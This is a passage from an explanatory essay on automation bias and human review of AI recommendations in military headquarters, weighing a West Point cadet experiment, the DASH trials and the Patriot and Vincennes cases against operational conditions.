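They would also have taken a risk, because a real missile could have destroyed their radar while they waited. In self-defence, then, a delay can be decisive, and limits set in advance may have to replace part of a last-minute review. A headquarters planning a strike on a launcher usually has longer. Even if the launcher might move in twenty minutes, a three-minute check leaves most of that time. At the 2023 panel, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether the need for human judgment means that humanitarian law effectively sets a speed limit. The law doesn't specify a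 number of seconds, but an officer who cannot assess the civilian harm in the time available has a legal problem as well as a practical one.

Review takes time, and people sometimes reject good advice when they review it. The Vincennes case shows how serious that mistake can be. A headquarters therefore needs to measure the errors that review introduces as well as those it prevents.

### From a classroom to a headquarters under attack

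The cadets' 8.3% is not a reliable estimate for an operational staff, and there are reasons to expect the true rate to be higher. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to be wary, whereas a fielded tool may be right for days. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show how an analyst's attention changes by the sixth hour of a night shift.

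The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. It did not test whether people notice something the software fails to report, such as a launcher that never appears on the screen.

Other differences could help an operational staff do better than the cadets. Officers may have years of experience, know the area, and have colleagues to ask. They usually have more than ten seconds to decide, and they know that people may die if they are wrong. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services, and officers later in their careers. Allied staffs would need their own experiments, because West Point's cadets come from a single army and have had an unusual amount of AI education.

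The DASH trials are closer to headquarters work because trained personnel had to solve planning problems under pressure. But participants in the third trial had only an hour for a set of problems, the organisers added the effects of weather by hand, and nobody was in danger. The Patriot crew did believe they were under attack, but a small crew with a minute to save itself is not much like a large staff that plans over several hours.

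The percentages therefore carry over poorly to real conditions, but some of the broader findings are likely to hold. There is little reason to think that danger and exhaustion make people better at finding subtle errors, or that officers under fire will distrust a display they have learned to trust. An exercise could come closer to real conditions if its designers planted errors on the third night, after two days of almost faultless recommendations, with some communications down and half the usual staff on duty.
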